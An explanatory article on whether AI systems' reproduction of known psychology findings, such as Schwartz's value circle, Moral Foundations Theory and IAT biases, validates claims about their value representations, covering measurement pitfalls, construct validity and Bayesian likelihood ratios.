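# Can recovering known psychology findings validate an AI's value representations?

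## What does it mean to validate a value representation by recovering known findings?

Researchers who claim to know how an AI system represents values need to show that their methods work. A common way is recovery, which means showing that the system, or a method applied to it, reproduces a result psychologists have already reported for people. They then treat a match as a reason to trust the method where nobody knows the answer in advance.

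An early and unusually clear example concerns social attitudes. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, worked with word vectors: lists of about 300 numbers, one list per word, which a program computes from the words that tend to occur nearby in a large body of text (here some 840 billion words of it, from the web). Psychologists had long measured people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they pair concepts. People are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words. Word vectors have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues put a geometric quantity in their place, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is high when two words occur in similar contexts. For each flower or insect word *w* they computed

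*s*(*w*) = (mean cosine of *w* with the pleasant words) − (mean cosine of *w* with the unpleasant words)

They then subtracted the average *s* of the insects from the average *s* of the flowers and divided by the standard deviation across all the flower and insect words, which gave an effect of 1.50. The psychologists who invented the IAT had reported an effect of 1.35 from 32 participants. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two figures are not on the same scale, because their "subjects" are words. But both effects are large and point the same way. The method reproduced every documented association they tried, including eight known IAT results such as a preference for European-American over African-American names and a link between men's names and careers.

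Caliskan and colleagues began with flowers and insects because the inventors of the IAT had also validated their test on these attitudes, which nearly everyone shares and nobody minds. They then turned to race and gender, and finally proposed new uses for the method. Researchers could use it as an easy first check on associations that nobody had yet tested in people. If further tests supported the method, they might also apply it to the writings of historical populations, who cannot take an IAT. Caliskan and colleagues also argued that the match adds to the IAT's credibility, so they treated the same agreement as evidence for both the new method and the old test.

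Word vectors are now old technology, and the question today is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most of the human results that researchers try to recover from these models come from two psychological theories.

### Two theories of what people value

Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (some versions add liberty). Its creators wanted to explain both what moral judgments have in common across cultures and how they vary. Researchers usually measure these concerns with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ). In its first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For example, their rating of "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" counts towards their care score. The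 theory also predicts that concerns about care and fairness, which protect individuals, will correlate with each other, as will concerns about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups. Psychologists call these two clusters the individualizing and binding foundations.

The other theory comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and covers both moral and nonmoral values. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as mental representations of goals that people need in order to survive, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. The original theory arranges ten values in a circle, placing two values closer together the more compatible they are, because some goals are easy to pursue in the same action and others conflict. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) is opposite conservation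 (conformity, tradition, security), and self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power, achievement). The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience, and a later version divides the same circle into nineteen values.

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with short descriptions of a person. One item for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents mark how much the person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The circle also predicts how the values relate to other variables. For example, religiosity has its highest correlation with tradition and its lowest with hedonism, and the correlation should fall steadily along both arcs from tradition to hedonism.

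Both theories draw on questionnaire data from many countries, which is a large part of their appeal to AI researchers. They provide a ready-made list of values and a pattern among them that a method may or may not recover.

### Answers, internal directions and explicit frameworks

"Value representation" can mean three quite different things in this literature. In each case, researchers treat something in a model, or in a framework they apply to it, as standing for values.

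The simplest value representation is a profile of answers. A researcher gives a model the MFQ or Schwartz's questionnaire, scores the replies as one would a person's, and treats the scores as the model's values. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review a large body of such work in *Large language model psychometrics*. When they refer to a model's personality or values, they mean "systematic response patterns" that a psychological test can measure, and they make no claim about whether a genuine psychological state underlies these patterns.

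Other researchers study a language model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A concept such as benevolence may correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked for one direction for each of Schwartz's ten values. They collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots, had a model answer them, and had a second model label whether each answer expressed a given value. For each value, they took the average activity over the answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over those that did not. The result is called a concept vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it runs, which is called steering, raised the model's scores for that value on Schwartz's own questionnaire.

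Han and colleagues did all this twice, once with no instruction about values and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritise the value in question, and then extracted the axis shared by the two resulting vectors. To test whether these axes recovered Schwartz's theoretical circle, they flattened the ten shared axes into two dimensions, which kept 72.5% of the variation, and compared the result with the circle using Procrustes analysis, which fits one set of points to another as closely as possible. The fit was fairly strong for the four broad groups of values (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7) and better than random baselines for the ten separate values. The axes for the *difference* between prompted and unprompted answers did not form such a circle. Han and colleagues concluded that the shared axes capture the meaning of values and do not overlap merely by chance. The plotted result comes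 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that is well behind current systems, though they also evaluated several others, including two Qwen3 models from 2025.

Studies have taken the same approach to Moral Foundations Theory, but their results agree less. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn, during their initial training on text, the same separation between foundations that appears in text labelled by people, and concludes that they encode moral concepts "in a way that is isomorphic to human judgment". *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also finds distinct but related directions for six foundations, yet finds no evidence of the split between individualizing and binding foundations. This null result is hard to interpret because the test had only ten distinct splits to compare, so even a perfect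 result would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck, which falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard.

In an explicit framework, the researchers specify the list of values themselves and build a system around it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, wanted to simulate how particular people write reviews, talk online and move around a city. Their system represents each of Schwartz's ten values as a number that changes with the situation. For example, after an exhausting day at work, hedonism may rise and self-direction fall. A separate component, trained on records of real behaviour, then picks the candidate action that best fits the values active at that moment. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses the nineteen-value version as a set of labels for detecting values in text. It uses the circle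 both as an "inductive bias" (an assumption that guides what the system learns) and as an "evaluation lens" for judging the output.

### Constructs and construct validity

Psychologists had to justify naming test scores after qualities they could not observe directly, such as benevolence or anxiety, long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a machine. Such a quality is called a construct, and researchers must infer it from indicators. The standard treatment goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which introduced the term construct validity to a wide audience. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

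They explain it with an imaginary test, X. Suppose scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. It isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. The researcher therefore collects more evidence and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair students' thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend. Confidence in the anxiety interpretation comes from the whole pattern, including the near-zero correlations. Psychologists now speak of convergent validity when measures of the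 same or related constructs agree, and of discriminant validity when measures of different constructs do not.

We need a theory to know which correlations should appear. Cronbach and Meehl called the relevant part of this theory a nomological network, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable facts. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network, and at least some of the laws must involve observable facts. Schwartz's circle is a small example of such a network. Some of its links are between constructs (benevolence lies near universalism and far from power), and others connect constructs to conduct and belief, such as the link between tradition and religiosity. When Han and colleagues compared their ten axes with the circle, they were checking links between constructs.

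Recovering known findings is a legitimate part of this scheme. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first trusted the thermometer because its readings agreed with what felt hot, and that Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions. Both of these existing standards were rather poor, but agreement with them was enough to get the instruments started. Support for the thermometer then grew as different observers got similar readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, people no longer relied on touch to correct a thermometer. In Cronbach and Meehl's view, even this much evidence leads scientists only to adopt a construct, never to prove it correct.

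Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people", and the reference to people matters a good deal for AI. Lin (2027) applies this point to language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*, arguing that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score and does not transfer with the test from one kind of respondent to another, because "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean".

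### Three claims that a recovery may support

A recovery can serve as evidence for at least three claims, and authors do not always say which one they have in mind.

The descriptive claim is that the system gives an accurate account of people's values. Zhang and colleagues need this claim to be true because they aim to simulate human behaviour. It must also be true for anyone who hopes to use models as testbeds for studying human moral thought, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* proposes.

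The possession claim is that the system itself holds such values. A system could understand very well what benevolence means without being benevolent. Han and colleagues write of "the model's inherent values learned during training", which sounds like a possession claim, but they take the recovered circle to show that their vectors capture what value words and value-laden answers mean.

The correctness claim is that the values are the right ones, or at least good ones for an AI system to act on. An anthropologist can describe a community's morals accurately without sharing them, and can share them even if they are wrong. Caliskan and colleagues, for example, faithfully reproduced a racial preference but treated it as a hazard for any software that might screen job applicants.

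Lin draws related distinctions between describing a model's behaviour, using it to simulate people and using it to explain human thinking, and argues that more ambitious goals require more evidence. All three goals involve claims within psychology, however, and none involves a claim about correctness.

### The argument and its five premises

The argument starts from the observation that a value representation shows a pattern also found in people, such as Schwartz's circle. The conclusion is that the representation captures values, and that its output deserves some trust on questions where there is no human result to check it against. Getting from this match to that conclusion takes five premises.

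1. The method did not build in the recovery. If a researcher's procedure would produce a circle from any model whatever, then finding a circle tells nobody anything about this one.
2. The model did not recall the result. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and psychology papers and questionnaires may be part of it. Contamination is the usual word for the presence of test items, scoring rules or published results in a model's training data.
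3. The result is true of people. A method that faithfully reproduces a mistaken finding has reproduced a mistake.
4. The score means the same in a model as in a person. Psychologists require something similar when they compare two human groups, and call it measurement invariance: the instrument must relate to its construct in the same way in both.
5. Matching people is what correctness requires. Without this, the most exact likeness of human values leaves open whether an AI system ought to have them.

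Some claims need fewer premises than others. The descriptive claim doesn't require the pattern to mean the same thing in the model as in people, because a model can describe human values accurately without holding any. It does require the finding to be true of people. Anyone who wants to go beyond the known result must also assume that the model isn't just recalling it. A model that had memorised Schwartz's circle would describe people correctly on that point but give no reason to trust it on the next. The possession claim also needs the fourth premise, sameness of meaning, because it treats a pattern that indicates values in people as evidence of values in a machine. The fifth premise is needed only for the claim of correctness. Someone who says that a model has values of its own, and that they are the right values because they match ours, needs all five.

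## Which human findings do language models reproduce in their answers?

The argument starts from a match between a model and people, so we need to know how good the match is. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's profile of answers with the answers people gave to the same scenarios or questionnaires. Models reproduce a good deal of the human profile, but how much depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement. The same answers can look almost perfect by one measure and poor by another.

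### Moral ratings

In the best-known example, from 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared how GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and people rated 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The scenarios included mild wrongs, such as yelling at a server, and severe ones, such as harming another person. The model's ratings correlated with people's at .95, and the match held across demographic groups, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique that also reports an experiment with reworded versions of some of the scenarios.

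A correlation of .95 sounds as if the two sets of ratings were nearly identical, but correlation ignores some large differences. To compute it, a researcher turns each set into standard scores, by subtracting the set's average and dividing by its standard deviation, and then averages the products:

*r* = average of (people's standard score × model's standard score)

Suppose people rate the wrongness of four acts as 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale, and a model rates them 5, 6, 7 and 8. Subtracting the averages wipes out the difference between the two sets, so *r* = 1 even though every rating is off by four points. A model that answered 1, 4, 7 and 10 would also get *r* = 1, because dividing by the standard deviation hides the exaggerated gaps between acts. Here are both cases beside a third model that puts the acts in reverse order:

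| Model's ratings (people: 1, 2, 3, 4) | Correlation | Difference in averages | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | +4 | 16 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 1 | +3 | 14 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The third model gets every comparison between acts backwards. It still matches people exactly on average and has the smallest mean squared error (the average of the squared misses), so no single column would be enough to pick out a good model.

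Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found the stretched pattern in real data when they compared two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's. But Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, and that it tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, whereas the human ratings took 57 different values. Part of that difference may arise because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere on the scale, while a model's reply tends to be a round number. Even so, the models gave identical scores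 to situations that people saw as very different.

Newer models match human moral ratings more closely, though which model does best depends on the measure. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, took 72 of the scenarios from the 2023 study, wrote 72 more, and had 727 Americans rate them all from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). Correlations with the human averages rose from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and were a little lower on the new scenarios than on the old ones. But Qwen-3-32B, a fairly small open model, had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.57, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5 and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. An error of 1.00 means that GPT-5 was typically off by about a point on a nine-point scale. On the older scenarios, its overestimates and underestimates almost exactly cancelled out, so comparing only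 the average ratings would not have revealed these errors.

Dillion and colleagues split their human participants into random halves and found that the two halves differed by 0.23 points per scenario on average. That difference was statistically significant too. By a test of whether the gap is exactly zero, people would therefore fail to match other people, so the size of the gaps that Grizzard and colleagues reported matters as well as their number. The models' errors are still well above the 0.23-point difference between the human halves. Taking square roots of the errors above gives typical errors of about 0.75 points for Qwen and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. This kind of average runs somewhat higher than the simple average used for the 0.23, but not by enough to explain the difference.

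Agreement is also weaker outside short moral scenarios. GPT-4.1, another 2025 model, predicted answers to 36 survey questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries, and its predictions correlated at only .60 with the national averages.

### Uniform answers and the order of the options

All these comparisons use average ratings, so a model may match them and still completely miss how people disagree about moral questions. In one scenario from *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, participants judged whether it was acceptable to hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees. About 30% gave this the lowest possible score, 1 out of 7, while 33% leaned towards calling it moral and chose 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT answered 2 every time, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, answered 3 every time.

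In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested text-davinci-003 on studies from Many Labs 2, a large project in which psychologists repeated 28 earlier studies. They used the 14 studies that could work as plain text and ran each about 1,000 times at the model's default randomness setting. In six of the 14, nearly all the runs gave the same answer, which left too little variation to analyse. They called this the "correct answer" effect. One of the six studies used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five.

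Park and colleagues tried to recover a central finding of Moral Foundations Theory, that self-described conservatives tend to treat loyalty, authority and sanctity as more relevant to morality than self-described liberals do. They needed runs with each political label to make the comparison, but the model called itself conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they listed the same options in the opposite order, it called itself liberal in 99.3% of runs, yet its moral-foundation scores leaned to the right in both conditions. The model's political label therefore depended on the order of the options and had no sensible connection to its moral-foundation scores. A researcher who used only the original order could have reported a "conservative model with conservative moral foundations" and mistaken this for a successful recovery.

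Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order of the options changed, so the flip was an extreme case even in 2023. Benchmarks cited by Dillion and colleagues suggest that larger and more recent models are generally less sensitive to wording and formatting. Still, reversing the options takes very little effort, and without that check it is hard to know whether a model's answers depend on the content of the options or their order.

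The lack of variety in models' answers has lasted longer. Dillion and colleagues asked each model to rate every scenario 500 times. Of the ways they tried to approximate the spread of human opinion, the spread of these repeated ratings was among the worst, including for GPT-5. Researchers have tried two ways to work around this.

Researchers can make a model's answers more varied by giving it a different persona on each run. In a pilot study reported in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier gave models personas with demographic details and personality traits and reran studies from Many Labs 2. The personas multiplied the average variance of the answers by 2.4 and raised the share of studies in which the models' result agreed with the human one from 7.7% to 37.5%. The replication rate therefore depends partly on the prompt. Personas are much better at adding variety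 than at capturing particular people. In a family survey, Llama 3.3 (an open model from Meta) used the demographics of 16,000 real participants to answer as each of them, and the correlation between its answers and theirs was only .28.

The other way is to ask the model directly how people's answers would be distributed, such as their average and standard deviation or the share of people who would choose each option. Dillion and colleagues found that this generally works better than repeated questioning. It also changes what the result can show, because a correct estimate of how many people would find an act acceptable supports the descriptive claim but not the possession claim.

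### Effects in experiments

Many findings in psychology are differences between conditions. Researchers show two groups slightly different texts and see whether the answers change. The usual test of replication requires the new effect to be statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) uses this test, following Many Labs 2. By the same test, the model in Park and colleagues' study reproduced three of the eight original findings they could analyse, while the human participants in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four of the eight.

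The standard lets through some very odd results. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups

One of the three successes was the less-is-better effect, in which people can judge a cheaper gift more generous than a more expensive one if the cheaper gift is expensive for its kind. The original study found *d* = 0.69 and Many Labs 2 found 0.78. The model's effect counts as a replication even though it was 9.25, so large that the two groups' answers hardly overlapped. In another study, people thought a teacher was more likely to call on them if they hadn't prepared for class (*d* = 0.39 originally, 0.18 in Many Labs 2). The model produced a much larger effect in the opposite direction (−2.49), and a check for significance alone would have missed the reversal.

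Uniform answers help explain these inflated effects because *d* is the difference between group means divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a change of wording shifts average ratings by 0.1 on a seven-point scale, with 100 respondents in each group. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* is about 0.07 and the test statistic *t* is about 0.5, far below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If a model's ratings shift by the same amount but have a standard deviation of only 0.2, *d* is 0.5 and *t* is about 3.5, which is statistically significant.

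Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning*, repeated eight studies of human moral and legal judgment with four models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. GPT-4's answers were clearly the closest to people's, though agreement varied a lot between studies. Even where the models' answers correlated highly with human answers, the models tended to show larger effects than people did, partly because their answers varied less.

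The largest test of this kind also used models that are now old. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, first ran 154 published experiments on GPT-4. It reproduced 76.0% of 618 main effects, which are the simple differences that each factor makes. It reproduced only 47.0% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. When GPT-4 did reproduce an effect, it usually got the size wrong. Only 19.44% of the confidence intervals around its effects contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were too large.

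The published version of the study covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. They also produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

In the first version, GPT-4 gave a matching significant result for 76.0% of the main effects that people had shown, but it also gave a significant result in 71.6% of the cases where people had shown no effect. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore a very poor guide to whether people would show the effect at all, and most of the useful information was in the direction of the result.

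Some of the human null results could be wrong, because small experiments miss small effects that a model with less noisy answers might detect, but this is unlikely to explain so many cases. Li Ning, who led the project, attributes the inflated effects partly to noise in human experiments, since people get distracted. The pilot by Wong and Maier also counts against missed effects as an explanation. For findings that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2, which used large samples and so was less likely to miss real effects, the models agreed with the human result only 14.3% of the time with personas and never without them.

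Two weaknesses in these results bear directly on values. Tsinghua University reports that replication rates fell sharply when experiments touched on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, where the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms. The second weakness, with interactions, also appeared in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024), which tested 133 findings from marketing research on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only about 27% of the 22 interactions. Schwartz's circle and Moral Foundations Theory are mostly claims about how several variables relate to one another, so the rate for main effects is arguably less relevant to them than the rate for interactions.

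Some researchers compare the sizes of effects across many experiments instead of counting successes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large projects that did this and found correlations of roughly .5 and .85 between the models' effect sizes and the human ones. In both projects, the models overestimated the human effects. This overestimation does not show up in a correlation, for the same reason that stretched moral ratings do not.

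More recent models can sometimes reproduce the size of a human effect. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people judged the accuracy of political headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. They turned every human observation into a prompt with a short description of the person, and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and model answers. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors, the label explained about 0.3% of the remaining variation in people's ratings and 0.2% in those of GPT-5.2, a frontier model when they tested it. For Llama 3.2, a very small older model, it explained 16.8%, more than fifty times the human figure. All the models reproduced the direction of the effect.

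Hoq and Weninger also compared how far the labels moved the ratings of each headline. The shifts in GPT-5.2 and Gemma 2, an older Google model, correlated almost equally with people's (.86 and .85), but GPT-5.2's were about as large as people's and Gemma 2's were smaller. So not all language models exaggerate, although one experiment on news headlines can't show that newer models have stopped exaggerating in moral judgments.

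### Moral foundations in more capable models

If GPT-5 tracks people's moral ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, we might expect moral profiles to converge on the human one as models improve. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 short vignettes, most of which describe someone violating a single moral foundation. An employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, for example, violates loyalty. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. For each foundation *f*, the measure was a difference in averages:

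Δ(*f*) = average, over the vignettes for *f*, of (model's rating − people's average rating)

The models ranked violations of the moral foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, with the largest gap on loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Kirgis also found that loyalty, authority and sanctity clustered across models, as the theory predicts, but care was strongly related to sanctity and authority rather than to fairness. Kirgis suspects this is because every company trains its models to avoid toxic output, whatever else they value.

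These results are consistent with the rising correlations in the work of Dillion and colleagues. Their scenarios range from extremely moral to extremely immoral, so a model can get a high correlation mostly by rating kindness above cruelty. Nearly all of Kirgis's vignettes describe something bad, and the study compares kinds of badness. A model that was half a point too lenient about disloyalty would lose very little correlation on Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, but its profile on Kirgis's vignettes would look quite different from the human one.

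Kirgis calls the findings preliminary. There is only one human sample, the models gave few responses, and the design can't show which stage of training causes the drift. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from early 2025. Evidence from another task also suggests that newer or larger models aren't consistently closer to people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and measured how far their preferences on nine features were from people's. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest, at a distance of 0.6. The later GPT-4o and o1 models were mostly at 0.9 to 1.0, slightly further away than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in its family, was at 1.2, while Haiku, the smallest, was at 0.9 to 1.0.

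### Verdicts and reasons

A model can also reach the human verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collected new judgments, and the reasons for each, from people and several models on 500 items adapted from ETHICS, a set of moral questions for testing AI systems. Several of the models closely matched the majority human verdicts. Their reasons more often concerned harm, respect, safety, justice or the general wrongness of the act, while people more often mentioned promises, trust, doing good and the details of the situation. A study that recorded only verdicts would miss this difference, which matters more than the matching verdicts if the aim is to show that a model represents loyalty or benevolence as people do.

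How well models recover human reasons depends on how researchers ask for them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, revisited a test in which professional philosophers had listed the considerations that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When models wrote an analysis, they scored poorly against these lists, with 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, two frontier models from 2026. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to list the considerations, as the philosophers had, the same two captured 88.0% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had written.

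This is a fairer comparison, and Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know much more about moral reasons than the original scores suggested. But a longer list is more likely to include any given consideration, and the models listed more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from 53.5% to 86.2% when it wrote lists, almost level with the two frontier models.

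## How much should a recovered finding raise our confidence?

Language models, including some small, old ones, reproduce many human findings. How much a match should raise our confidence in a claim about values depends on how often a model would reproduce the same finding if the claim were false, which we can't learn from the match itself.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the exact relationship. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

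odds after a recovery = odds before × (chance of recovery if the claim is true ÷ chance of recovery if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence favours a hypothesis over its rival when this ratio is above one, favours the rival when it is below one, and makes no difference when it is exactly one (Steele and Werndl 2016, *Model-Selection Theory*).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a model represents values roughly as people do. If it does, it has a 0.95 chance of reproducing a known finding, such as the opposition between benevolence and power. The table shows how the researcher's confidence should change after the model reproduces the finding, depending on the chance that a model that represents values differently would also reproduce it.

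| Chance that a wrong model recovers the finding | Likelihood ratio of a recovery | Confidence after a recovery | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, the researcher learns almost nothing from a success, and more successes of the same kind don't help much. Ten independent recoveries multiply the odds by only about 1.7, which brings confidence to 0.63. That figure is too high if the recoveries share a cause, such as a psychology textbook in the training data. In the extreme case where all ten succeed or fail together, they count as one recovery, and confidence stays at 0.51. Relations between Schwartz's values are likely to have this problem because they all follow from one circular arrangement, so a model that has this arrangement, for whatever reason, will get many of them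 right at once.

Failing to recover a finding changes the odds that a model is correct more than recovering one does. If a correct model fails 5% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a single failure halves the odds, and it would take about thirteen further recoveries to make up for it. A recovery can therefore be weak confirmation even when the test is a useful screen. Screening works best with findings so basic that a correct model would hardly ever miss them. If a correct model had a 0.99 chance of success and a wrong one still failed 10% of the time, a failure would cut the odds tenfold, while a success would only multiply them by 1.1. Caliskan and colleagues' opening test with flowers and insects makes sense as such a screen, since a method that missed such a common attitude would probably not be worth trying on anything else.

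These numbers are invented, but some real ones are close. In the first version of Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4 showed 76.0% of the main effects that people had shown and 71.6% of those they had not. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, the same as in the bottom row, although it bears on a different claim, that people show an effect given that GPT-4 does. The comparison also puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, because the 76.0% includes only effects in the right direction while the 71.6% includes both directions. If spurious effects were equally likely to go in either direction, the ratio for an effect in a stated direction would be about 2.1, which would raise a researcher's confidence from 0.5 to only 0.68.

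### The ways a claim can be false

A claim about a model's values can be false in several ways, so the chance of recovering a finding when the claim is false is an average over those ways, weighted by how plausible each is. A model with random associations would almost never produce Schwartz's circle. A model that had learned only which value words tend to occur in similar sentences might produce it quite often, and a model that had memorised the theory would nearly always produce it.

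Suppose these three possibilities have weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, and would produce the circle 1%, 85% and 98% of the time. The weighted average is about 82%, so a recovery has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the researcher considered only the random model, the ratio would be 95.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against treating the refutation of one rival hypothesis as strong evidence when other rivals remain. In an example Mayo takes from the other side of the debate, someone sees a white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is infinite. But one white swan gives very little reason to think that the share is 90% rather than, say, 30%.

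Han and colleagues' comparison with random baselines makes it unlikely that the circular arrangement of their axes is an accident. This supports their conclusion that the axes capture what values mean, whether the model holds those values or merely understands them. It does little to show that the model holds them, because a model that merely understood them would presumably produce the same circle. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore close to one, however well the axes fit.

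### Affirming the consequent

A correct model would show the effect, but an incorrect one might too, so showing the effect does not prove that a model is correct. Logicians call the mistake of assuming it does affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers who use neural networks to study the brain often reason in ways that allow this mistake.

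Guest and Martin reconstruct a common argument as follows. If a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do. The output does correlate, so the model does what people do. This argument is valid, but they think nobody would accept its first premise if it were stated openly. The plausible premise is the reverse, that if a model does what people do, its output will correlate with human data. We can't deduce from that premise and a correlation whether the model does what people do.

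Their example is two clocks that look the same from the outside, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but you can't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one.

Guest and Martin also complain that researchers don't treat failures as they treat successes. Changes to a photograph that a person can't see can make an image-recognition network label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who took the network's earlier successes as a sign that it sees as people do rarely conclude from this failure that it doesn't. They tend to say that it needs different training or an extra mechanism. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) applies Guest and Martin's reasoning to language models and adds that negative results support a valid inference. If a correct model would show the effect and this one doesn't, this one isn't correct. If a correct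 model would show the effect only 95% of the time, a failure, like a success, can only change our confidence by some degree, but researchers who ignore failures still discard the results that should change it most.

A match is still some evidence for a model. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* illustrates the fallacy of affirming the consequent with a Socrates who is always in a foul mood when he rises early. We can't deduce from his foul mood that he rose early, because he may be grumpy on other days too. But his mood is some evidence of an early start, and the less often he is grumpy on other days, the stronger that evidence is. Affirming the consequent amounts to assuming that he is never grumpy on other days. In the same way, treating a match as proof of a model amounts to assuming that a wrong model could never reproduce the finding.

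We can test how easily other models reproduce a finding by running them on the same task. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, that its developers trained further on more than ten million decisions people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in many kinds of experiment, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) replies that Centaur's good fit to human choices is unsurprising because it was trained to fit them. The paper also reports tests of other language models on the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. These models had no special training on the task and used only retrieved information about its structure. Their fit to human behaviour was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were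 not statistically significant.

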